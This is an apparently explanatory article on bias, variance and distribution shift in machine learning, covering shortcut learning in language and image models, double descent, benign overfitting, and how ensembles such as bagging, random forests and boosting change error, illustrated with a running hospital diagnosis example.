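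In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this example. They trained a linear classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed, to predict whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. After adding 20% label noise, they inserted an artificial token throughout each review. The token matched the label for 70% of the reviews in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but for none in the shifted test. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7%, with reported spreads of only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

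A model trained with invariant risk minimization, which adds a penalty when the best classifier differs between the two halves of the training data, scored 75.8% before the shift and 67.2% after it. An engineer choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would have picked the other one, which scored 11.7% after the shift.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a less artificial test, in which classifiers had to tell two professions apart from short biographies and could use gender as a shortcut. They resampled the data so that 99% of people in one half of the training data and 80% in the other had their profession's typical gender, while nobody in the test data did. After this shift, classifiers with standard training averaged 28.3% accuracy on the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% on the five most distant pairs, such as DJ and nurse.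 Accuracy was probably higher on the distant pairs because gender adds less when the rest of the biography already separates the professions well.

### When runs with the same score learn different rules

Now suppose that the marker and the shadow each agree with the label for 90% of the first hospital's patients. When they conflict, each is right half the time. A rule that follows the marker, a rule that follows the shadow and a rule that tosses a coin between them all score 90%, so the training data give no reason to prefer one, and the random seed may decide. At the second hospital the shadow is still right for 90% of patients, while the marker is right for 10%. If 60% of training runs follow the shadow and 40% follow the marker, the results are:

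| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a run that follows the shadow | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a run that follows the marker | 90% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 58% |
| Chance that two runs disagree about a patient | 9% | 39% |

Two runs disagree about a patient with conflicting features 48% of the time at either hospital. Overall disagreement is higher at the second hospital because 82% of its patients have conflicting features, compared with 18% at the first.

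In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, 100 times on the MNLI dataset. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples. The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the words in the second. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

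| | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, all pairs where shared words mislead | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, which counts "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer. The average run scores well below that, so the runs share a bias that causes much of the error, and they all fail on passive sentences. The runs also differ from one another. On the swapped pairs, these differences probably reduce the average error, because variance lowers error in Domingos's decomposition when the main prediction is wrong.

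The runs also seem to fall into distinct types. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did relatively well on these pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the training loss. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that the loss has many minima that a flexible network can reach equally easily, and that small chance differences therefore determine which one a run reaches.

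D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Held-out accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Choosing the run with the best held-out score would therefore hardly have helped on HANS, though it would have helped somewhat on sentences with spelling errors, where the correlation was about 0.4.

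They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was small on ordinary test images and much larger on heavily pixelated ones:

| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Brightened images | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
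| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The 50 networks, trained with different seeds, had almost the same accuracy as each other on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Kohavi and Wolpert's variance, which is half the disagreement rate, roughly doubled from 0.12 to 0.25. Variance made up about a third of the total error on ObjectNet, and bias and noise made up the rest.

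Held-out scores can differ by several points between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy on one language task had a variance of 18 across five fine-tuning seeds, a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some of this kind of spread comes from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that when the smaller BERT was fine-tuned 1,000 times on a paraphrase task, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from real differences between the trained models.

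The largest recent test uses artificial data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between cities. They then fine-tuned each one to give the angle between two lines that connect four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median accuracy was 89% on new questions of the same kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models on questions that mixed the two groups.

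The pretraining loss did little to identify the runs that generalized well. Only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best, about what a random choice would give. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, so an engineer who repeats only the fine-tuning may greatly underestimate the variance. Such checks are rare for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning a large model with several seeds is expensive.

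### Why training favours shortcuts

In the example where the marker agreed with 95% of labels, training produced the best rule for the first hospital. But neural networks also tend to rely on simple features when more complex ones predict the labels equally well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, where "bias" means a preference, not the error of an average prediction.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure simplicity bias. In one of them, every input has 50 coordinates. One coordinate is simple, and a single cut-off on it predicts the class with 95% accuracy. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternate over seven intervals, so a network needs six cut-offs to separate them, but any one of these coordinates then predicts the class perfectly.

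Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94% to 95% on held-out data. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple coordinate between examples, accuracy fell to 50%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points between runs. The networks had not used the 49 better coordinates, although they could have learned to. Networks of the same size reached 100% with the same number of examples once the simple coordinate was removed. Despite their high test scores, the original networks were therefore fragile under shift and made avoidable errors even on the training distribution.

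The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with two perfectly predictive coordinates, one simple and one slightly more complex. In that setting, gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the simple coordinate.

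The loss function may be one reason. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is the predicted probability minus the label, so a positive example that gets a probability of 0.5 has ten times as much influence on the weights as one that gets 0.95. When a simple feature already classifies nearly every example confidently, little gradient remains for learning a second feature.

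The optimiser and the architecture also affect which shortcuts a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent favours simple functions and that large learning rates strengthen the effect. In their toy example, a network had to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned the positions and did no better than guessing when the positions changed. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used this shortcut. More data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut, because the new examples contain it too.

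Shah and colleagues' datasets are artificial, and "simple" is hard to define for natural images or text. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines it rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The preference for simple features seems less absolute in real data, since only some BERT runs partly avoided the word-overlap shortcut. A reasonable guess is that all runs rely on a shortcut when it is much easier or more predictive than the alternatives, and that the random seed matters when the shortcut and the alternatives are closely matched.

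A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspicious cue, such as a negation, while preserving the relation between the sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that correlated with the labels in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, relied on six. On sentiment data, they found no cue that the classifiers relied on. Both models are old, and the results may not apply to current large language models used as classifiers.

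### What a high score guarantees

A score of 95% on 10,000 held-out patients is good evidence that the classifier will be right for about 95% of future patients from the same distribution. It also limits the harm from a mild shift, because by the standard bound the new error is at most B times the old error. B is the largest ratio of new to old density for the input and label together, since the relation between them may change too. In the first marker example, patients with a misleading marker go from 5% to 90% of the total, so B is 18 and the bound is 90%, which equals the marker rule's error after the shift. If B is unknown, the score supports a claim about another hospital only when combined with an assumption about how different that hospital is.

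Retraining with other seeds can expose a problem but can't rule one out. When two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least half the rate at which they disagree. This bound can be calculated without labels, and the 51% disagreement on ObjectNet implies an average error of at least 25%. Agreement gives no such bound, because classifiers can make the same mistakes. The networks of Shah and colleagues had almost identical accuracies and all relied on the same coordinate. Similarly, the runs that follow the marker agree about every patient while misclassifying 90% of them.

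A more direct check is to change a suspected shortcut and see whether the predictions change. Shah and colleagues did this by shuffling a coordinate, and Ravuru and Srivastava did it by rewriting sentences. The results need to be reported separately for cases where the shortcut helps and cases where it misleads. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews in which an inserted actor's name usually went with a positive or a negative verdict. It scored 87.0% when the name matched the verdict, 75.9% on the original reviews and 57.4% when the name pointed the wrong way. The pooled accuracy was 73.9%, close to the 75.5% on held-out data, so the average showed almost no sign of the problem.

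Such a check can find only the shortcuts that someone thought to test for, and its result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the hospital retrains its classifier, even on the same data, it should repeat the check, because the new version may have learned a different rule that gets the same held-out score.

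## Do very large networks escape the tradeoff under shift?

The most accurate image classifiers are usually large networks, and they mostly remain more accurate than other classifiers after a natural shift. Yet according to the classical tradeoff, large networks should have low bias and very high variance, because a network with a million weights can fit 25,000 training images exactly, including any with the wrong label. A covariate shift could then increase the variance further, as it did for the cubic in the polynomial example, whose variance was small on the training interval and large outside it.

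### Double descent

Geman and colleagues claimed that variance rises with the number of hidden units. Their own measurements on neural networks didn't really support this, which they blamed on training runs that had not converged. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) tested the claim again in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They drew 50 resamples of a training set, trained a network with one hidden layer on each, and repeated this for many widths (numbers of hidden units). Bias and variance both fell as width increased on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The same happened with only 100 training images, although they had to tune the step size of the training algorithm separately for each width.

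They also trained 100 networks of each width, using ten seeds on each of ten training samples, to separate the two sources of variance. Once the networks were over-parameterised, seed variance fell towards zero as they got wider. Sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. So more flexible networks do seem to depend more on their training sample, as the classical account predicts, but this dependence doesn't seem to keep growing as that account expects.

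Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, following the classical U-shape. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. At the peak, there is essentially only one way to fit the training data exactly, and the model has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy label. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a fit with small weights, which bends less.

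Yang and colleagues explained the shape of the error curve by measuring its two parts. In their experiments, bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell, like a bell. The total can then take three shapes:

- If bias is much larger than variance, the error falls steadily. This was the most common result.
- If variance dominates, the error rises and then falls. They saw this for cross-entropy with 10,000 training images.
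- If bias dominates in small networks and variance near the top of the bell, the result is double descent. They saw this after replacing some training labels with random ones, which raised the variance.

Double descent is therefore not a general property of large networks, and variance may be bell-shaped even when the error never descends a second time. The bell shape also appeared with other architectures and datasets, and Yang and colleagues point out that it is visible in Neal and colleagues' charts.

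A simple model shows where such a bell can come from. Yang and colleagues analysed a network without any nonlinearity, whose first layer is random and fixed, trained on practically unlimited data without noise. With d inputs and p hidden units, the network can use only p random directions out of the d in which the inputs vary. Let γ be p/d, and choose units in which the true function has an average square of 1. When γ is below 1 and the ridge penalty is close to zero, each run captures a random share γ of the function, so the average prediction is γ times the truth:

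```
squared bias  =  (1 − γ)²
variance      =  γ (1 − γ)
total         =  1 − γ
```

| Hidden units per input (γ) | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance is low in very narrow networks because they learn almost nothing in any run, and in wide ones because they learn nearly the whole function every time. Since the data are unlimited, all the variance in this table is seed variance, which Neal and colleagues saw disappear in wide networks.

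Yang and colleagues conjecture that variance falls in large networks because of regularisation. In their experiments, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the variance. But Neal and colleagues found that variance fell even without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, so an explicit penalty can't be the whole explanation.

### Bias and variance on damaged images

Yang and colleagues then tested their networks on shifted data, using the 15 kinds of image damage in CIFAR-10-C. The networks were versions of ResNet34, an image network with 34 layers, with widths from 2 to 64 (the standard width is 16). For each width, they trained six networks with squared loss, one on each half of the three CIFAR-10 splits described earlier.

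Both bias and variance were higher on the damaged images than on the originals, and most of the added error was bias, meaning that networks trained on different halves of the data mostly made the same new mistakes. This is plausible, since none of them had trained on fog or heavy blur, and a different sample of clean photographs wouldn't have helped.

They also compared networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers, built from the same kind of block. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on both the original and the damaged images, so something like the classical tradeoff holds for depth, though not for width. But the differences in variance were only around 0.01, much smaller than the changes in bias, and the deeper networks were usually more accurate on both test sets. The one exception to the pattern in bias was on the original images, where the widest 50-layer networks had slightly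 more bias than the shallower ones. Yang and colleagues attributed this to training difficulties.

The result on damaged images has several limitations. The networks are small by the standards of 2026, and artificial damage is only one kind of shift. The bias figure also includes noise, so some of its increase may come from images that the damage has made unrecognisable. Under other shifts, variance can make up a considerable share of the error. In D'Amour and colleagues' test on ObjectNet, variance between seeds accounted for about a third, although they measured right-or-wrong decisions instead of squared error.

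### Bias and variance on individual images

The results so far are averages over a whole test set. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, measured bias and variance for each test image separately. For ImageNet, they trained 20 copies of ResNet-50 with different initial weights and different resamples of the training data. Among correctly classified images, those with more squared bias also had more variance, and the two were roughly equal. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fit the relationship with an R² of 0.977, compared with 0.979 to 0.996 for three smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance. Very small networks didn't show the pattern.

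This doesn't contradict the classical tradeoff, because the tradeoff compares different models on the same data, while the alignment compares different images for the same model. The alignment may only mean that hard images tend to have both high bias and high variance.

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues give a more precise explanation based on calibration. Suppose ten networks are each completely certain, and that nine say "pneumonia" and one says "no pneumonia" for every patient in some group. The average prediction is 0.9 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the average prediction is calibrated, 90% of these patients have pneumonia, and its average squared error is:

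```
0.9 × (1 − 0.9)²  +  0.1 × (0 − 0.9)²  =  0.09
```

This equals the variance. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, compare predictions with the recorded labels, so what they call squared bias includes noise. The 0.09 is all noise if each of these patients individually has a 90% chance of pneumonia, and all bias if each X-ray shows for certain whether that patient has pneumonia. When the networks are less than certain, the squared bias exceeds the variance by the average of f(1 − f), which measures how uncertain the individual networks are.

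The argument depends on calibration, which a shift can destroy. Suppose only 60% of such patients at the second hospital have pneumonia, while the networks' outputs stay the same. The variance is still 0.09, but the squared error of the average prediction rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Networks that become overconfident on damaged images would produce a similar pattern, which may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found mostly added bias. The main experiments on alignment used unshifted test data, so they don't justify treating low variance as a sign of low bias at a new hospital. The classifiers that relied on the emergency-ward marker had no variance but were wrong for 90% of patients.

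### Why width can help under covariate shift

The peak of double descent is a particularly bad place to be when the inputs shift. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, show this first for ordinary least squares with p inputs and n examples, where p is less than n − 1. If the inputs are normally distributed and the true relation is linear, there is no bias, and the expected error (excluding noise in the test labels) is:

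```
noise variance × p / (n − p − 1) × average of (test variance / training variance)
```

The average is over the directions in which the training inputs vary independently of one another. Without a shift it equals 1. Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 2 in a third of the directions and ½ in the others, and that after the shift the variance is 1 in every direction. The average ratio is then ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 2 = 1.5. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1:

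| Number of inputs | Error before | Error after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| 990 | 110 | 165 | 55 |

The shift multiplies the error by the same factor in each row, so it adds the most error where the variance is highest, just below the point at which the model can fit every label.

Tripuraneni and colleagues study what happens beyond that point in random-feature regression, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and ridge regression fits the output weights. Their calculation becomes exact as the numbers of input dimensions, examples and hidden units grow in proportion. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the true relation is linear, with no direction mattering more than any other on average.

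In this setting a shift is hard if it moves the inputs' variation towards directions in which the training inputs varied little. The shift in the last table is an example. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, a wider network has no more bias than a narrower one. In the over-parameterised range, when the ridge penalty is close to zero, variance doesn't rise with width either. The two errors also lie exactly on a line as the width changes:

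```
error after the shift  =  constant  +  slope × error before the shift
```

For a hard shift the slope is at least 1, so anything that lowers the error before the shift lowers the error after it by at least as much. For example, with a constant of 0.1 and a slope of 1.5, widening a network so that its error before the shift falls from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers its error after the shift from 0.7 to 0.4, and the gap between the two shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. An easy shift, towards directions in which the training inputs varied a lot, gives a slope of at most 1. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern among ImageNet classifiers, where the slope for accuracy was above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images that human annotators agreed on.

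In this model, wider networks are more robust but not much more complicated. When the scale of the inputs doesn't change, an infinitely wide random-feature network has exactly the same error as a ridge regression on the original inputs whose penalty comes partly from the nonlinearity of the hidden units. Extra units mostly remove the randomness caused by having too few of them, and the result is a well-regularised linear model of a linear relation. This doesn't imply that flexible models generally extrapolate better.

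Some of the results also depend on the scale of the inputs and on tuning. Bias can rise with width if the shift changes the scale. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that was best for unshifted data, the error under hard shifts rose with width over part of the range. It never rose when they chose the penalty that was best for the shifted data. For infinitely wide networks, the same penalty is best for both if the scale doesn't change, so tuning only on data from the first hospital does less harm when the network is very wide.

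### When memorised noise stops being harmless

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every noisy label and still predicts well. In linear models, this happens if the training inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and very weakly in many others. The model learns the signal from the strong directions and memorises the noise using the weak ones. The memorised noise hardly affects predictions for new inputs, which also vary very little in the weak directions.

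A shift can remove this protection. Suppose the minor directions are faint patterns of pixel noise, and the second hospital's X-ray machine produces them at ten times the amplitude. The variance in those directions is then 100 times as large, and so is the error from the memorised noise. A negligible error of, say, 0.001 at the first hospital becomes 0.1 at the second.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, worked out when overfitting remains benign under covariate shift. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) had earlier covered a special case with independent inputs, in which the shift changes only how much the inputs vary. Tang and colleagues allow the test inputs to vary in any way with finite variance. They found that the outcome depends on how the variation in the major directions has changed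 and on the total variation in the minor directions, regardless of how it is spread among them. If that total is no larger than before and the change in the major directions is moderate, ridge regression learns about as fast as it would without a shift.

If the test inputs vary a lot in the minor directions, the excess error of ridge regression can fall as slowly as 1/√n. Principal component regression, which keeps only the major directions, still achieves 1/n if the signal lies mainly in those directions. Ignoring constants, the two errors at n = 10,000 examples are 0.01 and 0.0001. The simpler model does much better here because it has no coefficients in the minor directions that could fit noise.

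These theorems cover only linear models, and only shifts that leave the true relation between inputs and outputs unchanged. For large language models, they are most relevant to fine-tuning, where parameters far outnumber examples. Tang and colleagues give fine-tuning as an example of over-parameterised training. The theorems give a reason to check whether new inputs vary in ways that the fine-tuning data hardly did, but they don't predict how much accuracy a language model would lose.

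### When larger networks rely more on shortcuts

Size can also make a network less robust. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on two image datasets with a known shortcut feature. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. To discourage the classifiers from using the shortcut, the researchers weighted the training examples so that every combination of label and shortcut feature counted equally.

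Average error improved with size on both datasets, but the error on the worst group got worse:

| | Best small model, worst-group error | Models that fit all training data, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The emergency-ward marker shows how this can happen. Out of 1,000 training patients, the marker is misleading for 50 and the shadow on the lung for 150. After weighting, patients with a misleading marker count as much as all the others together, so the marker is right only half the time, while the shadow is still right 85% of the time. A small network can't memorise individual patients, so it does best by following the shadow. A large network can follow the marker and memorise 50 exceptions, or follow the shadow and memorise 150. Both give zero training error, so the weighting has no effect on it. Memorising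 fewer patients takes smaller parameters, which training favours, so the network follows the marker. It will then misclassify most new patients whose marker is misleading.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with extra noise inputs it can use to memorise examples. They also confirmed in simulations with 3,000 examples that larger models did worse on the worst group only when the shortcut was both right for most examples and a cleaner signal than the real feature. When the groups were balanced or the shortcut was removed, the largest models also did best on the worst group.

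This seems to be the opposite of what Tripuraneni and colleagues found, but the two studies use different data and different shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label stays the same, with no shortcut to prefer. In Sagawa and colleagues' worst group, the shortcut predicts the wrong label, so the relation between part of the input and the label has changed. The training also differs, since the weights affect only small models. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure average squared error, while Sagawa and colleagues measure the error rate in the worst group. The type of model does not explain the difference, because the Waterbirds experiment and the simulations also used random features.

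Sagawa and colleagues didn't split the error into bias and variance. But if every large network tends to learn the rule with fewer exceptions, retraining will produce the same mistakes, so most of the added error is probably bias.

Sagawa and colleagues got a lower worst-group error by discarding data than by making the network smaller. They removed examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. Larger networks then had lower average and worst-group errors than smaller ones. A large network trained this way had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weighting. Both methods require someone to know the shortcut and record it for every training example. Without weighting or discarding, small and large networks both had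 a high worst-group error, so a hospital that doesn't know about its marker can't protect itself by choosing a smaller network.

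## How do ensembles change bias and variance?

A hospital can also train several networks and average their predictions. If it trains them all the same way, each network and the ensemble have the same average prediction f̄ over training runs. Under squared error, the ensemble therefore has the same bias as a single network. Averaging can reduce only the variance, and it does so more when the networks' errors are less correlated.

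### The variance of an average

Suppose an ensemble averages M members, each with variance v, and any two members have correlation r, so that their covariance is rv. The variance of their sum consists of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

```
variance of the average  =  [ M v  +  M(M − 1) r v ] / M²
                         =  r v  +  (1 − r) v / M
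```

Adding members shrinks the term (1 − r)v/M towards zero but leaves rv unchanged. With v = 1:

| Members | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Ten members remove 72% of the variance when the correlation is 0.2, but only 27% when it is 0.7. Adding ninety more members hardly helps in either case. The formula is a special case of a decomposition by Ueda and Nakano (1996). *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reviews this decomposition.

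### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that differ only in their random seeds, and is meant to reduce seed variance. All members learn from the same training set, so chance features of that set affect all of them, and averaging can't remove the effect.

For the patient in the first table, the seed variance and the sampling variance were both 0.01. The covariance of two networks trained on the same data equals the sampling variance, so r is 0.01/0.02, or ½. An ensemble of ten seeds reduces the variance from 0.02 to 0.011, and adding more seeds cannot bring it below 0.01. The squared bias stays at 0.04 and the noise at 0.16, so the expected error falls only from 0.22 to 0.211.

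In general, r is the share of the variance that comes from sampling. Neal and colleagues found that seed variance almost vanished in very wide networks with one hidden layer while sampling variance did not, so a deep ensemble of such networks would gain little. But D'Amour and colleagues found that image networks differing only in their seeds disagreed on a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images, which leaves more variance for an ensemble to remove. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as a single network, both in training and for every prediction.

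### Bagging

The hospital would need fresh training sets to remove sampling variance. Bagging imitates them by resampling the hospital's existing set. The method, described in *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994), draws resamples with replacement, trains one member on each, and averages the members' outputs or lets them vote. If each resample is as large as the original set, a patient has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a given resample.

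According to Breiman, bagging works well for unstable methods, where a small change in the training data can greatly change the predictor. He counts decision trees, neural networks and linear regression with variable selection as unstable. For stable methods, such as nearest neighbours, the bagged predictor stays close to the original.

Least squares is also stable, and its simplest case shows why bagging hardly changes it. Suppose the model is a single constant, so the least-squares fit is the average of 100 labels with noise variance 1. This average has a variance of 0.01. The average of a resample varies around the original average by about as much again, so each bagged member has a variance of about 0.02. Any two members share the original sample, so their correlation is ½. By the formula, the average of ten members has a variance of 0.011, and the average of infinitely many has a variance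 of 0.01. Resampling therefore adds variance to each member, and averaging removes it. Least-squares fits with a few coefficients and plenty of data behave almost the same way.

By contrast, bagging can reduce the variance of a tree with one yes-or-no question. Suppose the tree predicts 1 if the patient's temperature is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The estimated cut-off varies between training sets, with a normal distribution centred on 38.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a patient at exactly 38.5 degrees, half of all training runs predict 1, so the variance is 0.25. A large bagged ensemble outputs the share of its trees whose cut-off is below 38.5. If the resampled cut-offs vary around the estimated cut-off in the same way as the estimate varies around 38.5, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The variance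 falls because the correlation between members is only ⅓ and resampling can't raise a member's variance above 0.25, the maximum for an output of 0 or 1.

Bagging can also add some bias. For a patient at 39.1 degrees, a single tree outputs 0.98 on average, while the bagged ensemble outputs 0.92, because the resampled cut-offs are more spread out. If the correct answer is 1, the extra bias cancels the reduction in variance, and the expected error stays at about 0.023. The members of a bagged ensemble all have the same bias, but it can be higher than the bias of one tree trained on all the data.

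### Random forests

Bagged trees tend to resemble one another, since a strong predictor such as temperature will be near the top of most of them. A random forest reduces this correlation by letting each split choose from only a random selection of the inputs. Each tree then fits less well on its own. Suppose this raises a tree's variance from 1 to 1.3 but lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3:

| Trees | Variance, bagging | Variance, random forest |
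|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Wood and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. The forest was less accurate than bagging when there were few trees and more accurate when there were many. Its individual trees had much more harmful variance than the bagged trees, but combining them removed more of it.

Since averaging removes part of the variance, it can also help to make each member more flexible than the best single model. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh exactly solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear predictors and found that a large ensemble works best when its members are regularised so lightly that they overfit.

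### Boosting

Boosting trains its members one after another, with each new member trained mainly on the errors that remain, and adds their outputs. *CSC 411 Lecture 4*, by Grosse, Farahmand and Carrasquilla, follows the usual textbook account, in which bagging is used to reduce variance and boosting to reduce bias.

For example, suppose the risk of a disease rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a measurement x goes from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly over this range. Each member of the ensemble is a decision tree with one question. Given unlimited data, the best such tree predicts ¼ when x is below ½ and ¾ when it is above, and its squared bias averages 0.021. Bagging doesn't change this bias, because every resample produces the same tree. Boosting fits a second tree to the difference between the true risk and the first tree's prediction. Adding it lowers the squared bias to 0.015, and further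 trees can bring the squared bias close to zero.

With limited data, each new tree also fits some noise, so the variance can grow as trees are added. Mislabeled patients are a particular problem, because good predictions for them keep counting as errors and later trees are fitted mainly to correct them. Engineers therefore limit the number of trees or add only a fraction of each correction. The trees also have to be trained in sequence, while members of the other ensembles can be trained at the same time.

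The textbook account is somewhat too simple. Wood and colleagues compared bagging with two kinds of boosting on artificial data, using decision trees with a single split. As they added members, the average effects of bias and variance stayed constant for bagging but changed for boosting, because later members specialise in different parts of the data. Since these members have different variances and correlations, the formula for the variance of an average doesn't apply to them.

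### Ambiguity and diversity

The variance formula describes what happens on average over many training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a similar relation for one trained ensemble and one input:

```
ensemble's squared error  =  average squared error of the members  −  ambiguity

ambiguity  =  average squared difference between a member's output and the ensemble's
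```

Suppose the four networks from the first table form an ensemble, and the patient has pneumonia. Their outputs are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared errors average 0.18. The ambiguity is 0.02. The ensemble outputs the mean, 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16, which equals the average error minus the ambiguity.

Ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. The ensemble's error can be higher than that of the best member, which is 0.04 here. The hospital could therefore do better with one network if it knew which was best for each patient.

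The ambiguity can be calculated without labels, and it sets a lower limit on the members' average error because the ensemble's own error can't be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity to decide which examples to label. They trained five networks on a simple step-shaped function, choosing each new training example as the one with the highest ambiguity out of 800 random inputs. The ensemble's error fell considerably faster than with randomly chosen examples. However, low ambiguity doesn't imply low error, because strongly biased networks agree even on inputs unlike the training data.

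Wood and colleagues average the relation over training runs and split the members' average error into its usual parts:

```
expected error  =  noise  +  average bias  +  average variance  −  diversity
```

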